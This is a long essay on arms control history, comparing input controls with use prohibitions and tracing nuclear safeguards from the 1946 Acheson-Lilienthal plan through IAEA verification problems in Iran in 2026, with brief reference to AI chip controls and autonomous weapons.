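# Input controls and use prohibitions in the history of arms control, and what they imply for AI

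## Controlling inputs and prohibiting use

In arms control, states that might fight each other cooperate to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the usual definition in 1961, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 formal arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

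States have limited weapons in two main ways. They have controlled what goes into a weapon, such as enriched uranium, precursor chemicals or rocket engines, or they have banned a weapon or some way of using it without controlling the inputs. Both approaches have worked in some cases and failed in others. Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would restrict the specialised chips that AI systems run on, and others would ban or limit weapons that pick their own targets.

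### Where a rule takes hold

Before anyone can fire a weapon, someone has to acquire the materials and equipment, design the weapon, produce it in quantity, store it and deploy it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort arms control measures by the stage of this life cycle at which they apply.

Rules on the underlying technology come earliest. An input control is a rule on the materials, equipment, components or production capacity that a weapon requires. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is partly an input control, because it puts the civilian nuclear plants of states without nuclear weapons under international inspection. Other input controls are supplier regimes, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which the states able to make a technology agree to restrict its export. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*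 that the would-be buyer is not a member of such a regime, so only the seller can break its rules. Members give up export earnings, and sometimes the chance to arm an ally, to keep others from acquiring a capability.

A weapon-type ban applies at a later stage. It forbids developing, producing, stockpiling and using a whole class of weapon but does not restrict the underlying technology. Under the 1997 landmine treaty, for example, a member state may still make explosives and fuses but may not assemble them into anti-personnel mines. Arms limits are milder because they permit a weapon but cap its number, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

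A use prohibition forbids using a weapon, or using it in certain ways, whoever possesses it. A use regulation permits the weapon but limits how, where or against whom a force may use it. One example is the 1907 Hague rule against bombarding "undefended" cities from the air. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is mainly a use prohibition. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not stop a state from developing or building them.

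Writers on the subject do not always distinguish rules on possession from rules on use. Scharre and Lamberth list the laser protocol alongside the landmine treaty under "complete bans" because they are comparing rules without exceptions to rules that apply only in some circumstances. In their survey, rules without exceptions hold up better in war. This distinction is separate from the one between possession and use, since a use prohibition can be just as absolute as a ban on a type of weapon. Absolute rules are also not always as simple as they look. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the drafters of the landmine treaty put the awkward exceptions into the definition of a mine.

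### Desirability and feasibility

A signed treaty may not restrain anyone, so Scharre and Lamberth call a measure successful when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, even if only partly or for a time. They also count unwritten restraint. By this test, legal form seems to matter little. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that has restricted exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985, is not legally binding, yet its members have complied, while governments broke binding treaties in both world wars.

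Their explanation of success has two parts. The first, desirability, weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and danger to political or strategic stability. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas is also useful, since the threat of it alone forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which restrict their breathing, narrow their view and worsen their aim. Most states have still given it up because, for them, the advantage does not outweigh the suffering and the likelihood that the other side would retaliate with gas.

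The literature calls that likelihood reciprocity, meaning that a state holds back because it expects its opponent to respond to a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. But reciprocity protects only those who can retaliate, and the Syrians whom Bashar al-Assad attacked with gas could not.

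Feasibility, the second half, has four parts: how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states have to agree.

Clarity matters because enemies can hardly negotiate during a war. They need a focal point, a line so obvious that each side expects the other to settle on it. "No gas" is such a line. If the rule allowed a little gas, and only against soldiers, each army would place the limit somewhere else and suspect the other of exceeding it. Countries must also be able to comply in practice. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to spare cities from bombing, and for a while both did. Then in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A rule that a navigation error can break will not last long in a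 war, and once it breaks, reciprocity speeds up the collapse.

States can verify compliance without inspectors. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to rely on their own satellites and other intelligence. Arms control is also easier when fewer states are involved. The Cold War treaties had the kind of intricate rules that usually fail. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the treaties succeeded because only two states had to agree and because the rules governed building and deployment in peacetime, when neither side was tempted to break them to win a battle.

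This scheme revises two earlier lists by legal scholars. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Medical compatibility refers to whether medics can treat the wounds a weapon causes. Field hospitals know how to treat ordinary bullet and shrapnel wounds, and the weapons that cause them have mostly escaped regulation, whereas states readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on an x-ray. Disruptiveness makes control harder. Dominant powers have often tried to outlaw weapons that threatened their position, but Watts finds that they almost never succeeded.

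Crootof (2015) looks only at bans and finds eight traits that favour them. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate, or is not very effective, and if other means can do the same job. It also helps if the prohibition is clear and narrow, an earlier rule prepared the way for it, the public cares, and enough of the states that matter are committed. In her account, most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons that could do something nothing else could. A narrow prohibition covers less, but vagueness can be a bigger problem. The 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", and Crootof suspects that this phrase kept some states from ratifying.

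All three accounts rely on hindsight, and Crootof grants that one could fairly regard every ban as unique. She also does not say how much weight each of her traits should get. Military value is the hardest to judge because the reasoning can easily become circular, with a weapon judged useless because states gave it up, and their giving it up then explained by its uselessness. Gas is some evidence against this circular explanation, since it was demonstrably useful and most states abandoned it anyway. Horribleness is also hard to judge. Scharre and Lamberth concede that which weapons count as acceptable or inhumane depends on precedent and is "not always logical", since it is hard to say why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war.

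### What inspectors see

A second explanation concerns information. Arming cost about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, so it is puzzling that they seldom do. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this answer is incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting its rival inspect it.

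Inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also show how best to attack the base. Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit what it learns. This is the detection and disclosure trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

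They work it out in a model with two states. State B may secretly invest in arms. State A may respond with war or an arms build-up of its own, or it may offer B better terms for staying as it is. Suppose first that A has only its own spies and satellites. An agreement can then hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. One period of secret arming costs B k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to B than being treated as a caught cheat. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement instead of letting it collapse, and A can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. B loses the reward if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, and also if it fails but A detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is less than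 one, discounts payoffs that arrive a period later.

If τ is too low, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. But openness also improves A's prospects in a fight, and above a certain level A does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the bargain. No agreement is therefore possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than B can safely allow. If inspection posed no risk to B, some level of openness would always be enough, however great the temptation to cheat.

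The years between the world wars fit the model well. The naval powers capped their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without inspectors. A battleship was enormous and took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made civil aircraft could soon turn out bombers, so only close inspection would have given any assurance, and Britain refused it. Inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down.

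By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes to make them. Inspections could have proved this, but they would have covered the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the office that guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspections, American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

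Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States at first demanded inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect a forbidden missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

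The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the share that the trade-off caused may be much smaller. The trade-off also doesn't explain when states reach agreements. In her later book, Vaynman argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics makes agreements more likely, because a state that had been sure its enemy would cheat becomes less sure and may risk a deal with heavy monitoring.

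In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, a ban on making nuclear bomb material needs less intrusive monitoring than a ban on turning that material into a warhead. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are large and few, and they produce the material slowly. Turning it into a warhead is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as tests of conventional explosives. The input is easier to monitor in this case only because the plants are large, few and slow.

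### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe generalise that last point. Almost every technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the label alone explains little. The important differences between technologies lie on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It depends on physical features, how much the military and civilian versions differ in development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Less distinguishable technologies need closer monitoring. A warship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, but an enrichment plant looks the same whether the uranium is for a power station or a bomb.

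Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology, and it is highest for cheap technologies with many applications. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspection can harm the host's security by revealing information about its wider military. An inspector who tours a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or ships, while one who tours its vehicle factories may learn a good deal about its whole army.

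Combining the two scales gives four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe tested them on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era, from artillery to cyber weapons. Some of these changed character over time, so there were 29 episodes in all.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: intercontinental missiles after 1970. (2 episodes) | Inspection would reveal too much, but states can limit it or do without. Example: warships between the wars. (16 episodes) |
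| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary, and states can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology. (6 episodes) | A "dead zone": inspection is necessary and intolerable. Example: anti-satellite weapons. (5 episodes) |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch spacecraft and test missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both programmes, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

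Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control as their capabilities grew. The first ones were few and simple, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without special verification measures. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

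Scholars disagree about both cases. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change between 1964 and SALT to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets themselves had come to look different, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that discusses those differences at length. Both developments happened in the same years, so a single case cannot separate their effects. Vaynman and Volpe count anti-satellite weapons as a failure of arms control because no agreement emerged, whereas Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because the superpowers tacitly held back from pursuing them. States may therefore show restraint over a technology in the dead zone even if they cannot reach a verified treaty on it.

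The evidence is also uneven across the cells. The claim that agreement comes easiest for distinguishable niche technologies rests on two episodes. Three of the six episodes in the nuclear cell produced no agreement. The dead zone has one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that the convention's serious verification problems support their theory.

The dataset's exclusions matter more for input controls. It covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors and fuel pumps, enabling technologies, logistics or general means of production. Vaynman and Volpe had a sound reason to exclude these items, since most would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements, which would have overstated the support for the theory. They do consider production where a particular weapon depends on it, as with bomb material. But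 many supplier regimes restrict components and production equipment, so the 29 episodes give only indirect evidence about how well such controls work.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting states' behaviour instead of their capabilities. Other states can observe the effects of a forbidden act without entering factories. But they learn of a violation only after the damage has happened, while an input control, if it works, prevents the weapon from being built.

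The two explanations lead to five questions about any attempt at restraint. Does the rule control an input, a class of weapon, or a use? Who has to agree, and does that include the states that make the weapon or want it? How would the other parties detect cheating, and what else would they learn in the process? What substitutes are available to an army that gives up the weapon, or to a buyer whom the suppliers have turned away? Did states behave differently afterwards, and for how long?

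## Safeguards on uranium and plutonium

States have taken input control further for nuclear weapons than for any other kind. An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction fast enough to explode. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable amounts. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them (enrichment) requires an industry of its own. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor, and a state has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a shielded plant (reprocessing).

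The United States spent more than four-fifths of the wartime Manhattan Project's money on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. This suggests that producing the material was harder than designing the weapon. Designs are also easier to steal or reinvent than factories. A government that wants to keep others from building a bomb therefore has good reason to watch the material.

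### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that could police a promise not to build bombs, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough.

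Their main reason was that civilian and military nuclear programmes share many of the same steps. If all countries may enrich uranium for power stations, only their good faith stops them from going on to make bombs. Their neighbours know this, and suspicion then becomes a motive for secret work. Inspection would also be an enormous task. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the type that enriched uranium in Tennessee during the war, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, keeping track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The board doubted that able people would take the job, calling the motive for it "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An inspectorate that did no research of its own would also fall behind, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they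 have never heard of.

Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can be a raw material for explosives, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. The board thought control would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had worked as well. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every "dangerous" plant, while countries stayed free to do "safe" work such as research with small reactors.

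Under this arrangement, inspectors would not have needed to judge whether the owner of an enrichment plant wanted electricity or bombs, because any such plant in national hands would have been a violation. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil, and a seizure would have warned everyone else.

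Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, took an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones first, with controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

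*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects scholars' explanations of the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. The details of the plan gave some grounds for that suspicion. Acheson's committee expected control to start with raw materials, then extend to industrial plants and finally to explosives, and it left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Soviet mines would thus have come under foreign control while the United States still had its arsenal. The consultants also wanted the United States to remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

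The Americans were giving something up too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that its plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, because the Authority would need American knowledge and eventually American plants. A fairer timetable might have helped, but Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, and he may have been unwilling to accept any plan that opened Soviet territory to foreigners.

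### The treaty's bargain

Two decades later, governments settled for much of what the consultants had rejected, with plants under national control and inspectors checking them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing. A member may leave on three months' notice.

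According to Hatz's summary of Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. That removed the obstacle that had defeated Baruch's proposal, since neither superpower had to disarm first or admit inspectors to its weapons plants. The restrictions fell on all the other countries. Most accepted them, many because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb either, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

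### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, applies safeguards, a system of accounting, surveillance and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. INFCIRC/153, a model agreement from the early 1970s, sets out the terms. Bunn's *International Safeguards* summarises the agreement's goal as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through the risk of being caught early.

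Safeguards begin with the state declaring its nuclear material and describing the design of each plant that handles it. The original rule normally required the design description at least 180 days before material arrived. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build a plant, so that inspectors can plan their equipment and watch the construction.

The operator then keeps books, much as a bank does. The agency and the state divide the plant into zones and agree on points at which the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. From time to time the operator stops work and measures what is actually there. For each zone and period the following sum should come to about zero:

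material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After measuring a container's contents, they put a numbered seal on it. If the seal is intact months later, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone moves fuel out of a storage pond. When inspectors return, they compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count items, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory. They also check that the building still matches its declared design, because an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring points.

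INFCIRC/153 did not define a "significant" quantity of material or "timely" detection. An advisory group supplied figures for both in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make one bomb. Bunn gives it as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The goals for detection time depend on how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon, and range from about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium to a year for the low-enriched uranium used in power stations. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high, since a skilled weapons programme needs less.

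Inspectors can readily account for the fuel at a power station because it comes in large sealed assemblies that they can count. A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because the plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid and then becomes a powder. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, a 1 percent uncertainty in the yearly balance amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To reduce that uncertainty to one significant quantity, the operator would have to measure to within 0.1 percent.

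If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, a plant from which nothing has been stolen will often show an apparent loss of tens of kilograms. To hold false alarms to 5 percent, the agency would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 130 kg. Accounting alone would then detect a theft 95 percent of the time only if the amount stolen exceeded that threshold by another 130 kg or so, for a total of about 260 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities.

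More frequent balances only partly help. A monthly balance covers about 670 kg, so a 1 percent error is less than 7 kg. Over a year, random errors partly cancel and add up to about 23 kg, but errors from a badly calibrated instrument all go in the same direction and add up to 80 kg again. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up as residue inside the equipment by 1994. Nobody seriously suspected diversion, but inspectors could not measure the residue precisely until the operator had taken equipment apart and recovered it.

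At large reprocessing plants, the agency relies heavily on cameras, seals, its own measuring instruments and inspectors who are on site around the clock. This is practical because few countries without nuclear weapons have ever run such a plant. If dozens did, the 1946 board's worry about needing huge numbers of inspectors would seem much more realistic.

### Failures and repairs

Governments built most of the present system in response to particular failures. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use them peacefully. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had built its own reprocessing plant. The main exporters began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines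 in 1978. Members agreed to export listed items only under safeguards and to show particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included most of the important suppliers of the time, among them the Soviet Union and France, although France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France also gave up plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Denying exports had limits, because Pakistan turned to enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The group came to require buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, a rule that had grown out of the Indian test. It weakened that rule in 2008 by exempting India, for commercial and strategic reasons.

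Iraq exposed a different gap in the original system, which concentrated on checking what states had declared. Iraq was a treaty member, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year without finding anything wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with far wider powers discovered a large undeclared programme, some of it in buildings on the same site. One of its enrichment methods was a wartime American technique that the United States had dropped as inefficient, so exporters were hardly looking for it. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to extract bomb material from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors could react.

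The suppliers responded in 1992 by adding a list of dual-use equipment, such as precision machine tools. The IAEA's members approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Besides auditing each plant, inspectors may visit such places at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal undeclared work. According to the IAEA (2022), safeguards later placed greater emphasis on the "State as a whole".

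The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and whether a state has one in force affects what the IAEA is willing to conclude about it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, a weaker finding that would also have fitted Iraq in 1990.

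In North Korea the inspectors did catch the violation. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. Samples from its reprocessing laboratory then showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, froze its plutonium plants for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

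The response to North Korea's violations failed. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares North Korea with three other violators: Germany between the wars, the Soviet Union over an illegal radar, and Iraq after 1991. In three of the four cases, the violator cared far more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them. Kim Jong Il thought his regime was at stake, while the United States moved from threats to inducements once it had signed the Agreed Framework. Koch and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed because it includes only violations, so it cannot show how often the fear of detection has deterred a government from cheating. It does suggest that detection achieves little against a government that expects to survive the consequences.

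Khan then turned Pakistan's purchasing network into a sales business. From the late 1980s it sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. The Suppliers Group had assumed that only its members could make the technology, but Khan's network operated outside it. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes that December. A 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state, including those outside the supplier regimes, to control such exports and to criminalise trafficking by private dealers.

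### Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

Iran was one of Khan's customers. An opposition group revealed its undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and more than a decade of sanctions and negotiation followed. In the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits that went well beyond ordinary safeguards in return for the lifting of sanctions. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and for ten years could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

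President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran complied for a time before resuming the activities it had given up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The table compares the deal's main limits with where Iran stood just before the first Israeli and American air strikes.

| | Limit in the 2015 deal | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
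| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235, for 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg, for 15 years | About 9,875 kg |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment, for 15 years | Enriching |
| Additional Protocol | Iran applies it provisionally | Not applied since February 2021 |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitoring for 20 years | No access since February 2021 |

The limits would have run out even if the United States had not withdrawn. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, set its own provisions to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. The European parties restored the earlier UN sanctions a few weeks before that date.

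Inspectors still knew a great deal about the declared material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, puts the stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kg on the day the strikes began, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would need to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade. The agency could say much less about undeclared work. Its May 2025 assessment found clear past violations but, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, no evidence of a current secret weapons programme.

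On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that, as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had adopted unspecified "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. Iran has not explained where the uranium went.

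Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. In a statement the IAEA (2025) released on 19 November, Director General Rafael Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the next day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have entered only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and September.

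The IAEA said that by June 2026 it could not state the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. It had no current count of centrifuges because it had lost access to the workshops five years earlier. Iran had not reported on any of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material before the strikes. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but the agency could not determine from the images what the vehicles carried.

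The IAEA's latest report, of 13 November 2026, showed no improvement. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe the plant is in the bombed tunnels, but the agency doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors should normally check uranium enriched this highly every month, but they had not seen it for seventeen months.

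Iran's argument for keeping inspectors out is an extreme case of the trade-off between detection and disclosure. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that monitoring cannot resume while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on the programme, and insisted that nobody should disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the board meeting of 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Both sides may be partly right. Hiding the uranium protects it from another air strike and also keeps open the option of building a bomb, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is at work.

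### How much the controls explain

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and other forecasts at the time were as high as 25 or 30 within a couple of decades. Scharre and Lamberth therefore count the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the more successful cases of arms control, though they acknowledge some violators.

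The forecasts are a poor baseline, though, because many of them counted states that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted to. The low number also does not show which restraint was responsible, since safeguards, export controls, alliances and the treaty's promises all developed in the same decades.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2014 that controls on supply mattered much less than policymakers believed. He drew on the history of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium, in about twenty countries. Most had built a basic centrifuge good enough for a weapons programme, generally with small teams, ordinary workshops and little or no foreign help. If so, export controls can stop a state from buying centrifuges but not from making them. Kemp concluded that governments should work on the reasons states want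 the bomb.

The centrifuge also weakens Coe and Vaynman's argument that fissile material is comparatively easy to monitor because the plants are large, few and slow. The 1946 consultants had a huge diffusion plant in mind, but a centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain and uses comparatively little electricity. The agency has been unable for more than a year to locate one that Iran itself declared.

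Several states that tried to build centrifuges relied on foreign help, which counts against Kemp's argument. Pakistan sought parts across Europe, and Iraq hired German engineers. Iran bought designs from Khan's network in 1987 but did not begin enriching at Natanz until 2006. Libya bought whole sets of components and never got a working plant out of them. Kemp can reply that states import what is on sale because it saves time, so their imports don't prove that they needed foreign help. But building a few machines is much easier than running thousands of them together for months, and his historical evidence is stronger for the first task than for the second.

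Nuclear weapons programmes became slower and less successful after 1970. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven states that began a dedicated programme before then, and all seven got the bomb, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. The change coincides with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as one would expect if controls on inputs worked. Hymans blames bad management, because most of the later attempts came from governments whose leaders bullied their scientists and disrupted their work. With so few cases, both explanations fit, and they may reinforce each other, since a badly run programme needs foreign parts more.

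A lack of inputs cannot explain why the most capable states abstained from nuclear weapons. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has its own enrichment plant. Germany and the Netherlands host commercial enrichment plants. All three have an American promise of nuclear protection, and their publics would strongly oppose a bomb. Sweden had no alliance with the United States, studied a bomb seriously in the 1950s and 1960s, and gave it up for reasons of cost, strategy and domestic opposition. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 as its regional wars and white rule were ending.

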